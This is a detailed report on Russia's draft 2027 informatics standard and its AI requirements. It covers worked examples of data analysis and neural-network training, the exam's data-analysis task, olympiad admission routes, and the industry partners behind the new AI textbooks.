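Самылкина, Костенко and Волынчук give the fullest account of the new informatics requirements. They describe the new wording as approved, but take it from a draft order that the ministry had published by early January 2026. The journal accepted their article in May, and the ministry didn't approve the standard until September, so officials may have changed some of the draft's phrases before approval. No copy of the signed order has been found to compare with the draft, so the requirements below come from the draft.

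Later statements from the ministry's side broadly agree with the article. In October Maxim Kostenko told РИА Новости that a school must create the conditions for its graduates to understand the basic principles of AI and to use AI tools in their studies and everyday life. He is the article's second author and heads the institute that employs the third, so this is hardly independent confirmation. He was also describing a result expected across all subjects, which is much less demanding than the requirements for advanced informatics.

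| | Present standard | From September 2027, according to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Basic level | Understand what AI technologies can and cannot do in various fields | Also use existing AI software for routine schoolwork, without programming |
| Advanced level | Mainly understand data analysis, machine learning and AI | Carry out a data analysis, choose a type of model, use neural-network libraries and create intelligent systems |

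At the basic level the change is modest. Самылкина and colleagues observe that pupils already use chatbots at home. The researchers want schools to make that use systematic, safe, ethical and legal. They mention programs with recommendation or generative algorithms, such as those that suggest films or write paragraphs. Pupils meet the requirement if they can use such a program sensibly on an ordinary exercise.

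Suppose a school library wants to sort 500 short reviews of its books into favourable and unfavourable. A basic-level pupil could paste the reviews into a chatbot, ask it to sort them and look through the result. An advanced pupil should be able to label some of the reviews by hand, write a Python program that learns from those labels, and use it to sort the rest. The chatbot might well sort the reviews better, but the advanced pupil has a chance to find out why the program makes a particular mistake and to change the program or the data.

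The article uses the phrase "create intelligent systems" to mean building prototypes, such as a recommender that suggests items based on earlier choices, an expert system, a chatbot, a robot or a program built around a neural network that someone else has trained. It lists PyTorch and TensorFlow, two free collections of ready-made code for neural networks, and Jupyter Notebook, in which a pupil can run a program piece by piece and see each result. According to the article, pupils can use these tools to build systems *po obraztsu* (by following an example). In a typical lesson, the teacher would probably hand out a working program and ask the class to change it.

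Following an example is a reasonable way to start, and most programmers learn new tools this way. But the requirement allows a wide range of standards. One pupil could change the name of a data file and run the program, while another could replace the model, compare the results and explain the difference. Both would have created something by following an example. The tasks that teachers and examiners set will determine how demanding the requirement is.

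The draft also has the clearest signs of the olympiad's influence on the curriculum. Самылкина and colleagues write that work on the new AI requirements will help pupils prepare for the AI track. They raise the requirements on computer networks from understanding to application, partly to help pupils who hope to enter university through the information security track. New programming skills include processing images with a convolution matrix like the one in Sverdlovsk's AI paper. If the ministry planned to bring the track into lessons, the draft reflects that plan, a year after the date Kravtsov gave.

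The timing doesn't quite fit his explanation. The draft was public by 8 January 2026, when the AI track had held its school and municipal rounds but not its regional and final stages. The drafters could have seen that many pupils were entering, but they must have begun work before the track had completed a season. The article gives other reasons for the revision: progress in AI, national plans for technology and the economy, and a state plan to improve mathematics and science teaching by 2030. The olympiad's popularity may have strengthened the case for more AI in schools, but it probably didn't prompt the revision.

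### From collecting data to interpreting results

The draft lists three main kinds of problem in data analysis. A class could illustrate all three with one set of data recording how far each pupil lives from school, how long the journey takes and whether the pupil walks or goes by bus.

- Regression predicts a number, such as the length of a new pupil's journey from the distance.
- Classification assigns a case to one of several known groups, such as walkers and bus passengers.
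- Clustering looks for groups of similar cases when nobody has labelled them in advance.

Clustering is the method pupils most often confuse with classification, since both produce groups. A classifier learns from examples labelled with the right answers, while a clustering program has no labels. Given only travel distances and times, for example, it may produce two groups that correspond to walkers and bus passengers, or two that correspond to nothing in particular. The Unified State Exam already includes a clustering task.

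The draft then sets out the stages of an analysis, which pupils must be able to carry out themselves. The class's first attempt to predict journey times might go like this.

1. Collecting the data. Each pupil records the distance and time of the journey every morning for two weeks.
2. Cleaning the data and judging their quality. One pupil has entered 1,500 where the others wrote 1.5, because she measured in metres. Another has left out the days when he was late. The first problem is easy to correct. The second is worse, since the missing mornings are probably the slowest ones.
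3. Choosing or building a model. The class tries a straight line, in which the predicted time is a fixed number of minutes plus so many minutes for each kilometre.
4. Transforming the data. The program needs numbers in consistent units, so the pupils convert everything to kilometres and minutes and replace "on foot" and "by bus" with 0 and 1.
5. Visualising the data. On a graph the points form two bands, a steep one for walkers and a flatter one for bus passengers. A single line passes between the bands and fits neither, so the class goes back to the third stage and draws two.
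6. Interpreting the results. The slope of the walkers' line shows how many minutes a kilometre takes. On the bus line, the fixed part is perhaps the wait at the stop. The class has to decide whether any of this would still hold in January, when the pavements are icy.

As the example suggests, the order of the six stages is only a rough guide, which a pupil who just memorized them would miss. Many analysts draw the graph first because it shows which model is worth trying, and some models require a transformation that others don't.

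The list also has no stage for testing the model on data it has not seen. A good teacher will include this under interpretation, but it deserves a stage of its own, because testing on new data shows whether a model has learned a pattern or only memorised its examples.

### One training step for a single neuron

The principles of neural networks, which Kravtsov promised to advanced pupils, come down to a calculation that fits on a blackboard. The 2025 guide describes an artificial neuron as an element that receives some data, applies its own function to them and passes on the result. The simplest version multiplies its input *x* by a weight *w* and adds a constant *b*:

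output = *wx* + *b*

This is the straight line from the journey example. Let *x* be the distance in kilometres, and let the output be the time in tens of minutes. One pupil walks 2 kilometres in half an hour, so *x* = 2 and the target is 3. Training has to start somewhere, and here it starts with *w* = 0.5 and *b* = 0. The neuron's first prediction is

0.5 × 2 + 0 = 1

or ten minutes, which is far too short. The usual measure of the mistake is the squared difference between output and target:

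(1 − 3)² = 4

Squaring makes every error positive and makes large errors count for much more than small ones.

Now the program has to find out which way to change *w* and *b*. It calculates how fast the squared error would grow if each of them increased slightly. These rates of change are derivatives, which pupils meet in upper-secondary mathematics. For *w* the derivative is twice the difference times the input, and for *b* it is twice the difference:

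for *w*: 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8

for *b*: 2 × (1 − 3) = −4

Both are negative, so increasing either number would reduce the error. The weight has the larger effect because the program multiplies it by an input of 2. Together the two derivatives make up the gradient. A gradient step moves each number against its derivative, by an amount that also depends on a chosen learning rate, here 0.05:

new *w* = 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9

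new *b* = 0 − 0.05 × (−4) = 0.2

The neuron's next prediction is 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2, or twenty minutes, and the squared error falls from 4 to 1. Repeating the step brings the output closer to the target each time.

| Steps taken | *w* | *b* | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.35 | 2.75 | 0.0625 |

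With these numbers, each step halves the distance to the target, but the result depends heavily on the learning rate. At 0.1, the neuron would reach the target of 3 in one step. At 0.2, it would overshoot to 5, return to 1, and keep alternating between the two. At any higher rate, each prediction would be worse than the last. A pupil who has tried this on paper or in a spreadsheet will have some idea what to change when a real network fails to learn.

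A large network does the same with a great many weights. Its neurons also apply a non-linear function to their results, for the reason illustrated by the Vasya task in the olympiad. PyTorch and TensorFlow calculate the derivatives automatically, so a pupil can train a network in a few lines of code without having seen a derivative. The draft requires pupils to use such libraries and to understand how intelligent systems work. It doesn't require them to calculate a training step, but a teacher could spend a lesson on it.

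The neuron in the example has still learned almost nothing useful. If the steps continue, *w* settles at 1.3 and *b* at 0.4, which means 13 minutes per kilometre plus 4 minutes. The error on the one training example is then practically zero, but many other lines pass through that point. Perhaps the pupil really needs 10 minutes per kilometre and spends another 10 waiting at crossings. That rule also gives 30 minutes for 2 kilometres, but for 5 kilometres it gives 60 minutes, while the trained neuron predicts 69.

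Training could not have revealed the mistake, because the neuron fitted its only example perfectly. The pupil needs many more examples, including some longer walks, and has to set some aside before training and judge the model by its error on those. It also helps to compare the model with a very simple method, such as predicting the average journey time for everyone. If the neuron can't beat the average on the walks that were set aside, there is no reason to use it. A model trained only on data from walkers will still predict a time for a bus passenger, with no sign that the prediction is unreliable, so the pupil has to know where the data came from.

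The olympiad's January paper left this part out, so teachers who model lessons on the AI track will have to add it themselves.

### How much fits into 272 lessons

The new requirements must share the advanced course with many other topics. Самылкина and colleagues set out to fit the requirements to the existing four hours a week, but the changes they describe at the advanced level are mostly additions. Pupils will have to diagnose simple faults in digital devices, set up network connections, work with electronic signatures and use data structures such as stacks, queues and trees. They should also be able to write small web applications with a database, edit sound and video, and publish their own programs online. Самылкина and colleagues trimmed the basic level with some care, for example by removing an old method of tracing programs by hand, but they name no comparable cuts for advanced pupils.

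The list is less alarming because schools will not have to test the new material on operating systems, which is there to support later topics. Some of the practical skills are also meant for project work, which pupils can do at universities, state technology centres for children or other organisations outside school. This is sensible where such places exist, but a pupil in a small town a few hours from the nearest university has fewer places to meet the same requirements.

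A proposal from 2024 shows how quickly AI alone could fill the time. Каракозов and colleagues designed a set of AI topics for grades 10 and 11 at both levels, based on the course's existing requirements and on an advanced textbook. It was never the official programme. For advanced pupils they suggest

- the history of AI and the main ideas of big data;
- analysing and plotting real data with the Python libraries Pandas, Matplotlib and Seaborn;
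- ontologies, which are formal maps of concepts and the relations between them;
- expert systems and decision trees;
- neural networks that classify;
- association rules, which describe what tends to occur together.

Each of these takes time to teach properly. For association rules, pupils would work with the Apriori algorithm, which finds products that shoppers often buy together. Checking every combination would take far too long, even for a small shop. Apriori uses the fact that a combination can't be more common than any of its parts. If hardly anyone buys caviar, the program can ignore every combination that includes caviar. Pupils can grasp the idea in a few minutes, but programming it, running it on real receipts and judging whether the rules it finds mean anything would probably take several lessons.

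At the basic level, Каракозов and colleagues would make AI a separate topic only in schools that extend informatics to two hours a week and add project work. In an ordinary one-hour course, it would remain a supplement to other topics. This agrees with the 2025 guide's view of the basic course in the lower grades. The two groups have a university in common and cite each other's work, so they are not fully independent, but neither stood to gain from understating how much AI a school could teach.

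What pupils learn about AI depends largely on how well they can program when they enter grade 10. The revisers expect them to have learned visual programming in grades 5 and 6 and text-based languages after that. A pupil who already writes Python fluently can start on Pandas in the first month. One who took the basic course, with its single weekly lesson, may need much of grade 10 to catch up, spending the four hours on loops and lists before neural networks. Hours in the revised federal programme will have to be allotted for one starting level or the other.

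### The trial in Moscow

According to Самылкина and colleagues, the revisers tried out the advanced requirements with upper-secondary pupils during the school year, monitoring whether they could manage the extended list. The pupils came from Moscow schools through two programmes, IT-Vertical and IT-Class, and had their sessions at the mathematics and informatics institute of Moscow Pedagogical State University, where Самылкина works. The article reports that prototypes of intelligent systems were within reach of pupils in specialised classes who take informatics at the advanced level.

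The paper does not report how many pupils took part, which tasks they did, how long the tasks took or how many pupils failed, so a reader can't tell whether nearly everyone built a working recommender or only the best few in each class. There was apparently no comparison group.

The timing also limits what the trial could have contributed. The authors submitted the article on 29 January 2026 and revised it by 3 March, so they had at most two-thirds of a school year to draw on. The draft standard was already public when they submitted the article. The monitoring ran alongside the drafting, so it could at best have led to corrections, and the article mentions none that came from pupils' results.

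In an open discussion, teachers approved the principle that schools should use AI tools only for good reason, ethically and within the rules. Few teachers would object to that, but the article doesn't report that anyone asked them whether their own classes could carry out a full data analysis.

The trial still supports the claim that some well-prepared 16-year-olds can meet the requirements, and a standard that even these pupils could not meet would have been a bad one. But Moscow's IT classes attract pupils who already want to work in the field. In the trial, they also had a university's staff and rooms, and one of the people who wrote the requirements worked at that university. It is therefore impossible to separate the curriculum's effect on their success from the effects of these other conditions.

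An advanced class in an ordinary school may have a single informatics teacher who has never trained a model, and pupils who chose the subject because the school's only other advanced option suited them less. The trial included no such teachers or pupils, so it cannot show how many lessons such pupils would need, which requirements they would find hardest, or whether their teacher could help when a program failed.

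A more useful trial would have been easy to design. The ministry could have chosen 20 or 30 schools in several regions, including some in small towns, taught the same few units on data analysis in each, and ended by setting all the pupils the same task with data they had not seen. Even poor results would have shown which units needed more time. There is still most of a school year left to run a similar trial. Otherwise, the requirements will first be tested broadly on the tenth-graders of September 2027, in a course that counts towards their final years at school.

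## How AI content counts in exams and university admission

Pupils had to pass only Russian and basic mathematics to get a school-leaving certificate in 2026, according to Bashinform's *Minimum scores for the Unified State Exam (EGE) 2026 announced* (2026). The informatics exam is optional, and pupils take it mainly because a university course requires it. Самылкина and colleagues note that many of them chose advanced informatics for the same reason. An advanced class therefore spends two years working towards an exam score, and a teacher who runs short of time will be tempted to cut whatever the exam doesn't cover.

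The advice teachers receive also centres on the exam. In coko24.ru's *Рекомендации из анализа результатов ЕГЭ 2025 по информатике*, a regional assessment centre told informatics teachers first of all to follow changes in the next year's papers. In Kirov region, north-east of Moscow, training courses for teachers cover every type of exam task, and members of the exam commissions lead practical sessions. Бояринцева (2026), in *Методические рекомендации по совершенствованию преподавания учебного предмета «Информатика»*, recommends that teachers work out a universal procedure for one troublesome spreadsheet task and practise it with their pupils. Reviews of exam results focus on the exam, so they may exaggerate its influence on ordinary lessons.

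### The informatics exam

The Federal Institute of Pedagogical Measurements (FIPI) writes the exam for the education inspectorate, Rosobrnadzor. Candidates complete 27 tasks on a computer. Eleven of the tasks require a text editor, a spreadsheet or a programming environment. Every task has a short answer, usually a number or a few numbers, so a candidate gets no credit for a good program that prints the wrong result.

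The fullest recent description is FIPI's review of the 2025 exam, Крылов (2025), *Методические рекомендации для учителей*. Tasks 1 to 25 are worth one point each, and tasks 26 and 27 are worth two each, for a total of 29 points. Eleven tasks are at the basic level, and the other 16, worth 18 points, depend on advanced study of the subject. FIPI converts the points to a 100-point scale, on which six points become 40, the minimum score for university admission.

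More than 128,000 people took the exam in the main period of 2025. The average score was 55.8, over 80% reached the minimum, and about 800 scored 100. In 2026 the average rose above 58, the head of the inspectorate told Агентство «Москва». The share of school-leavers choosing informatics also grew that year, according to *Более 10 тысяч работ на ЕГЭ* (Агранович, 2026), though no national count of candidates was found. In Kirov region the number of candidates rose from 918 to 1,001, or about one in five of those taking any state exam. Бояринцева attributes the increase partly to local demand for IT specialists and to new digital courses at the region's universities.

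The 2025 description still applies. FIPI made no changes to the structure or content of any subject's exam for 2026, according to its *Планируемые изменения в КИМ ЕГЭ 2026 года*, and the inspectorate has kept the same model for 2027.

### What goes untested

One of the 27 tasks deals with data analysis. Крылов's list of skills for the other 26 does not mention machine learning or AI.

| Topic | Place in the exam |
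|---|---|
| Grouping, cleaning and plotting data | Task 27, worth 2 of 29 points |
| Programming, sorting, spreadsheets and databases | Several tasks |
| Predicting numbers or categories from examples | None |
| How a neural network works or learns | None |
| Testing a model on new data | None |
| The limits of AI tools and mistakes in their answers | None |

The second row is more relevant to AI than it may appear. A pupil who can read a file into a program, sort it and loop through it has most of the programming skills needed for a first machine-learning exercise. Preparing for the exam therefore teaches some of what pupils need for that exercise, even if the class never gets to it.

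FIPI comes closest to the last row in its self-study guide for 2026 candidates. *Навигатор самостоятельной подготовки к ЕГЭ-2026* lists checking whether information is reliable, for example by comparing sources, among the skills for the information technology part of the course. But pupils can get full marks on the five exam tasks it assigns to that part without checking whether anything is reliable. The tasks involve searching a database, two kinds of spreadsheet work, searching a text and analysing data. In the 2025 text search, candidates counted how often the letters "рук" occurred inside other words in three chapters of Turgenev's *Fathers and Sons*.

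Short-answer questions can test machine learning, though they make it hard to test judgement. The national olympiad's AI track uses typed answers for most of its third-stage tasks. FIPI could give candidates one file of examples and another of new cases, tell them which simple model to fit, and ask for its average error on the new cases. The answer would be a single number, and the question would cover testing a model on new data, a step the olympiad's January paper also left out.

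### Task 27 and the centre of a cluster

Until 2024, the last task in the informatics ЕГЭ was about processing sequences of whole numbers. ФИПИ's *Изменения в КИМ ЕГЭ 2025 года* replaced this with six stages of data analysis, from collecting the data to interpreting the results. The same six stages now appear in the draft of the 2027 standard.

The 2026 guide already lists the ability to carry out these stages among the programme requirements that the exam checks. On this point, the new standard therefore requires less change than Самылкина and colleagues suggest in their article, which presents the ability as an advance on the present standard.

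The 2025 task gives candidates two files of star coordinates. The first file has up to 1,000 stars in two clusters, and the second has up to 10,000 in three. Each cluster fits inside a rectangle of a stated size. The rectangles may be tilted but do not overlap. The second file also contains three stray points caused by interference, which candidates must ignore. The centre of a cluster is the star with the smallest total distance to all the others in the cluster.

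Suppose a cluster has only three stars, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (4, 0).

| Star | Distances to the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 and 4 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 and 3 | 4 |
| (4, 0) | 4 and 3 | 7 |

The centre is (1, 0). Statisticians call such a point a medoid. The average of the three positions is about (1.67, 0), where there is no star, so a pupil who averages the coordinates gets the task wrong.

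For the first file, candidates give the smallest *x* and the smallest *y* among the centres. For the second, they give the distance between the centres of the largest and smallest clusters, and the greatest distance from any centre to a star in its own cluster. They multiply each result by 10,000 and drop the fractional part. Stray points can make the greatest distance wrong. In the small example, the farthest star is 3 from the centre. If a candidate leaves in a stray point at (41, 0), the centre could still be (1, 0), but the greatest distance becomes 40.

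In Krylov's suggested method, the pupil first plots the stars in a spreadsheet, finds a condition that separates the visible clusters (such as *x* being less than 5) and deletes the stray points. A program then tries every star as a possible centre. For 10,000 stars in three clusters of similar size, it has to calculate roughly 33 million distances, which a simple program can do quickly.

This is a sensible exercise in handling data, but the pupil does the clustering by eye. A clustering program has to find the groups itself. One common method, *k*-medoids, starts with a guess at the centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, finds the new centre of each group, and repeats until nothing changes. For example, six stars might lie on a line at 0, 1, 4, 10, 11 and 14, with 0 and 1 as a poor first guess at the centres.

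| Round | Centres | First group | Second group | New centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1, 4, 10, 11, 14 | 0 and 10 |
| 2 | 0 and 10 | 0, 1, 4 | 10, 11, 14 | 1 and 11 |
| 3 | 1 and 11 | 0, 1, 4 | 10, 11, 14 | 1 and 11 |

The exam covers one part of this loop, finding the centre of a group that is already known. It also removes the hardest decisions, because the candidate is given the number of clusters and a limit on their size, and the wording guarantees that only one division fits. With real data, an analyst may have to decide whether there are three groups, five, or no meaningful groups.

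Task 27 is even less like training a model. In the single-neuron example, the program repeatedly changed a weight to reduce its error on a known answer. Task 27 involves no weights, labelled examples or predictions, and a pupil could solve it without having heard of machine learning.

FIPI's guide narrows the requirement further. For task 27, it tells pupils to plot numbers in a spreadsheet, spot anomalies by eye or by sorting, and calculate distances between points. Pupils don't collect data, because the files are provided, and the only interpretation they do is reading clusters off a graph. The guide lists only six practice problems for this task, against 26 for the text search task, which is worth half as much.

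### Who solves it

Among the four hardest tasks, candidates earned the largest share of available points on Task 27, both across Russia in 2025 and in Kirov region in 2026.

| Task | Skill | Russia, 2025 | Kirov region, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Writing a program to process text | 7.0% | 4.7% |
| 25 | Writing a program to process whole numbers | 10.2% | 10.9% |
| 26 | Processing numbers with sorting | 5.9% | 6.1% |
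| 27 | Data analysis | 14.0% | 11.8% |

The graph may help, because candidates can see whether they have divided the points sensibly before writing any code. Still, 14% is below the 20% that FIPI treats as the lower limit for a hard task.

The average also doesn't show how rarely candidates outside the top score band get full marks on the task. Of the candidates who scored above 80 in 2025, 60.9% got both points and another 18.6% got one. Among those who scored between 61 and 80, only 6.3% got both. Among those with 60 or less, the success rate on each of the last two tasks was under 0.8%, and Крылов thinks most of them never tried. In Kirov region, nearly half of the 2026 candidates scored 60 or less. A teacher whose pupils are aiming for 50 can leave out data analysis with almost no effect on their results.

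### The exam in 2027

FIPI published draft papers for 2027 in August 2026. The inspectorate proposed new topics for three tasks, as RT (2026) reported in *Рособрнадзор предложил изменить три задания ЕГЭ по информатике*. None of the new topics involved AI. Task 10 would have switched from text search to subnet masks, which divide up computer networks. Task 13, which had covered subnet masks, would have switched to following an algorithm step by step, and task 23 to problems about graphs (networks of points and links).

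After a public discussion, the inspectorate dropped the changes and told РИА Новости in mid-November that the informatics exam would stay on the 2026 model. It seems to have kept one small adjustment. *Опубликованы документы ЕГЭ-2027* (Аглиуллина, 2026) reports that the approved papers keep the structure but simplify how candidates enter the answer to one hard task.

That task is probably number 27. The October proposal was to shorten an answer from two lines of two numbers each to one such line, and the star problem required the two-line format. If so, the only announced change to data analysis is that pupils will type in fewer results. Whether they will also have less to calculate depends on the new wording.

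FIPI also planned to publish draft models for later years in some subjects by the end of November. Аглиуллина does not name the subjects. No announcement of an AI task in a future informatics exam has been found.

### Getting in through an olympiad

Winners and runners-up of the national olympiad, including those in the AI track, can skip the entrance exams only for degrees that match their olympiad subject. Each university therefore has to decide which subjects match which degrees.

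The faculty of artificial intelligence at Moscow State University (МГУ) accepts the national olympiad in mathematics or informatics for admission to its degree in applied mathematics and informatics. Its list of accepted olympiads doesn't divide informatics into tracks, so, read literally, it gives a winner in robotics or information security the same standing as a winner in AI. Mathematics winners also qualify, even with no experience of training models. The faculty could reasonably prefer this, since its students will need a lot of mathematics. The list sets no minimum exam score for olympiad winners.

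Other universities may treat the tracks differently. The first AI finalists competed in spring 2026, so applicants have been able to use the result in only one admission season.

The benefit of winning the separate All-Russian AI Olympiad is less clear. Winners receive additional points on admission, according to HSE University's *Registration for Russian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence 2025 Now Open* (2025), but a Учительская газета headline about the contest a year later mentioned 100 exam points. These could be two different benefits. An award of 100 points normally replaces the pupil's own exam score, so a pupil who scored 78 in informatics would gain 22 points. A bonus is added to the total of all the exams and is usually much smaller.

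Neither account gives the exact rule or a list of degrees. For contests other than the national olympiad, Russian admission rules have usually required winners to confirm such a privilege with at least 75 points in the matching exam. To use the result, a winner of the All-Russian AI Olympiad may therefore still have to prepare for the informatics exam, including the parts unrelated to AI.

HSE helps set the problems, sits on the jury, and says that many past winners have enrolled there. So the contest brings some pupils to a leading university, though pupils this strong might well have got in anyway.

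### Whether teachers will skip the rest

The argument that schools will neglect untested topics is that teachers have little time and their pupils are still missing easier points. In 2025 only 32.9% of candidates solved task 9, a basic spreadsheet problem. An hour on this task would probably raise an average pupil's score more than an hour on neural networks, which cannot raise it directly. FIPI's priorities after that exam were practical programming and spreadsheet calculations.

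Самылкина and colleagues seem to have had the exam in mind when they revised the requirements. They describe a new basic-level skill, estimating how long data take to transfer, as suitable for both school and external assessment. They mention no external test for the new AI requirements, pointing instead to the olympiad's AI track and to prototypes that pupils in specialised classes have built.

AI contests can motivate far more pupils than they reward, since tens of thousands enter and most of them must know they are unlikely to win. In the 2025 season of the All-Russian AI Olympiad, teachers could register, invite their pupils and receive certificates recording how those pupils did, which HSE suggests may help the teachers professionally. Projects have an advantage over both contests and exams, because a pupil can spend weeks on one dataset and has to explain what went wrong.

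But very few students receive these privileges. The most recent All-Russian AI final had about 60 contestants, while the informatics exam has well over 100,000 candidates a year. Olympiad preparation also takes place largely outside lessons, so schools have a reason to run an AI club for volunteers but much less reason to change what the whole class does in its four hours a week. Even a very good project does not replace an exam score.

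The two sides partly describe different schools. In Kirov region's lyceums, 38.9% of candidates scored above 80 in 2026, compared with 6.7% in ordinary schools. A lyceum teacher whose class already knows the exam material can spend a month on neural networks, and probably has a few pupils asking for it. In 28 of the region's 38 municipalities, no more than 15 people took the exam, and a teacher there may be preparing two or three candidates who still find loops difficult. The incentives for teaching AI are strongest where pupils already do well. For most advanced classes, the sceptics are likely to be right that AI will get a few lessons, mostly when no exam is near.

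Adding AI to the exam would change this, but it could also reduce the subject to a routine. That happened with Task 27, where FIPI turned a broad requirement into a question with four numbers for an answer. Teachers could drill pupils in a neural-network task just as they drill them in spreadsheets. Even so, data analysis has been part of every serious candidate's preparation since 2025.

The natural time for a change is 2029, when the first pupils taught under the new standard will leave school. If a sample task were published by September 2027, their teachers would have it before the two-year course begins.

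## Textbooks, software and teachers

The ministry's first approved AI textbooks are for younger pupils. The series, "Introduction to Artificial Intelligence", has one volume each for grades 5–6, 7–8 and 9. Prosveshchenie, a leading educational publisher, produced it with companies from the AI Alliance, and the ministry approved it for use from September 2026 under Order No. 973.

### The "Introduction to Artificial Intelligence" books

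Each book comes with videos, interactive quizzes and detailed guidelines for teachers, according to the AI Alliance's announcement in February. Pupils do the practical exercises on an online platform, using Russian generative models. The platform has no advertising, is rated suitable for all ages and doesn't require a login.

No table of contents or full list of authors could be found. The companies and the publisher say only that the books cover how AI tools work, what they can and cannot do, and how to use them safely and ethically. Elena Kazakova, an education specialist, is the only person in the announcement who speaks as a creator of the books. Her lecture slides, *Промпт для ИИ*, list her as director of the pedagogy institute at St Petersburg State University. The slides treat AI largely as a question of upbringing and include joy, empathy and sincerity among the ideas that schools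 should bring back. She has similarly described the textbooks as a search with pupils for ways to become "stronger, smarter, and more human". The books may therefore spend more time on living with AI than on the mathematics behind it, although the companies' specialists may have pushed for more mathematics.

Informatics isn't compulsory before grade 7, so a school that orders the first volume for grades 5 and 6 has to find an optional lesson or a club for it. From grade 7, the other two volumes fit best in advanced classes, since the basic course has little room for AI, as Самылкина and Салахова point out.

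### What grades 10 and 11 use instead

The series stops before grades 10 and 11, when advanced pupils have four informatics lessons a week. On 9 October Kravtsov said that an AI textbook for those grades was still in preparation, as Каримов (2026) reported in *В России разрабатывают учебник по искусственному интеллекту для 10-11 классов*. He had promised AI in advanced informatics for the school year that had begun more than a month earlier. He said that all teachers would get the book free but gave no date.

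In the meantime, advanced classes have the ordinary textbooks for advanced informatics. Каракозов and colleagues based their 2024 proposal for AI lessons on one of these, so a teacher can teach some AI with them. For practical work on neural networks, a teacher can add past papers from the olympiad's AI track and free tutorials from the makers of PyTorch and TensorFlow, many of them in English. A tenth-grader who has never studied AI could also start with the grade 9 volume, but an introduction for 15-year-olds is unlikely to go as far as the advanced course should. No survey of what advanced classes use has been found.

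By November 2026 the ministry had spoken of several new books, and news reports did not always make clear which one they meant.

| Book | Grades | Who is producing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Introduction to Artificial Intelligence", three volumes | 5 to 9 | Prosveshchenie and AI Alliance companies | Approved for use from September 2026 |
| AI textbook for upper secondary pupils | 10 and 11 | Not announced | In preparation in October 2026 |
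| Textbook for the separate AI course | Not announced; the course covers 5 to 11 | The ministry and large IT companies | In preparation in November 2026 |
| State informatics textbook with sections on AI | Not announced | Russian Academy of Sciences and Yandex | In preparation in November 2026 |

The textbook for upper secondary pupils may be part of the textbook for the separate course. Псковское агентство информации (2026) reported on the course textbook in *В России создадут новый учебник по ИИ*, after Kravtsov taught an open lesson at a Moscow school to start the course's trial. The ministry is also building an online platform for the course's practical exercises.

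The state informatics textbook is the more promising book for advanced classes. In an interview with Вести on 20 November, Kravtsov said he wants the book's AI sections to explain the mathematical foundations of AI, how developers create language models, how to write prompts, and how AI agents work. Probability theory and logic are also due to enter the programme.

Probability belongs there because a language model works by estimating which words are likely to come next. A class could build a tiny one by counting. Suppose the word "old" occurs 20 times in a book of stories, followed by "man" 12 times, "house" five times and "tree" three times. The estimated probabilities are

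12/20 = 0.60, 5/20 = 0.25 and 3/20 = 0.15

A program that picks the next word at random with these probabilities will write "old man" most often, but about one time in seven it will write "old tree". This shows pupils why a chatbot may give different answers to the same question. Modern language models use a neural network instead of a table of counts, which lets them take a long stretch of earlier text into account. A pupil who can use a loop and a Python dictionary could write the counting version in a lesson or two.

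Kravtsov did not tell Вести which grades the state textbook is for, whether there will be a separate advanced version or when schools will get it. If the book is meant for the first tenth-graders under the new standard, its authors had about nine months left to finish it, get the ministry's approval and have it printed.

### Companies as authors and suppliers

Russian technology companies founded the AI Alliance in November 2019. Its members include Sber, Yandex, VK and T-Bank, which all develop AI. The oil company Gazprom Neft, the steelmaker Severstal and the fertiliser producer Uralchem are also members, but they are more likely to be customers for AI. The announcement doesn't specify which members wrote which parts of the textbooks.

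Nadezhda Kolesnikova, Prosveshchenie's editor-in-chief, said that books on such a new subject had to be written by specialists working in AI. She also expects the partnership to continue because the technology keeps changing. The outdated pronoun exercise in the 2025 teachers' guide lends her view some support, since someone who works with these models every day would probably have caught it.

The announcement of the textbooks gives grounds for concern about commercial influence, although no published criticism on this point has been found. Alexander Vedyakhin chairs the Alliance's supervisory board and is first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board. He said that pupils with a real interest in AI would be able to develop their own solutions based on GigaChat, Sber's model. Yandex's director of education used the same occasion to credit her company's AI products with better exam results.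 Neither remark proves that the books favour these products.

Yandex is a member of the Alliance, is helping to write the state informatics textbook and takes part in the ministry's retraining of teachers. Its own programme, run with regional training institutes and teacher-training universities, taught more than 20,000 teachers to use AI in their work, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» обучил более 20 тысяч учителей использовать ИИ в работе* (2026). In a few years, a pupil could have a textbook Yandex helped to write and a teacher it trained, and practise on a model it sells.

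The main risk is probably that the authors will leave things out. An employee of a company that makes a chatbot may know its mistakes better than anyone but have little reason to devote a chapter to them. Pupils also tend to keep using the tools they learned first, which is worth a lot to a company with a competing product. However, the ministry had to approve the books, and a platform without advertising or logins gives the companies less opportunity to collect data on individual children than ordinary chatbot accounts would.

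Schools can't entirely avoid industry's products. PyTorch came from Meta and TensorFlow from Google, but anyone can download these libraries, read their code and run them without the company's permission. GigaChat and YandexGPT, by contrast, normally run on their owners' servers. If an owner changes its model over the summer, last year's exercise may stop working, and the teacher can't restore the old version. One easy precaution would be to write exercises that work with any chatbot and have pupils put the same question to two of them.

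The ministry plans to add a Russian AI model to "My School", the federal online system for schools, from 1 September 2027, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Более 250 тыс. российских педагогов прошли обучение работе с ИИ* (2026). The model would have trusted sources of information and a protected connection. It could reduce schools' dependence on individual companies' services, unless one of those companies supplies it.

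### Programs and the computers they need

No official equipment list for the AI topics in advanced informatics has been found. Judging by the requirements in the draft standard, these topics need fairly few programs, most of them free.

| Program | What pupils do with it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Write programs that read, clean and analyse data | Almost any working computer; no internet once installed |
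| Jupyter Notebook | Run a program piece by piece, with tables and graphs shown under the code | A browser; it can run offline on the same computer |
| PyTorch or TensorFlow | Build and train neural networks without calculating the derivatives by hand | A 64-bit system and a large one-off download; a graphics card only for bigger models |
| GigaChat or YandexGPT | Generate, summarise or translate text, and test the answers | An internet connection throughout, and usually an account |

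A class needs only one of the two neural-network libraries, and for a first project it may need neither. Pupils can fit a straight line to journey times in plain Python or a spreadsheet.

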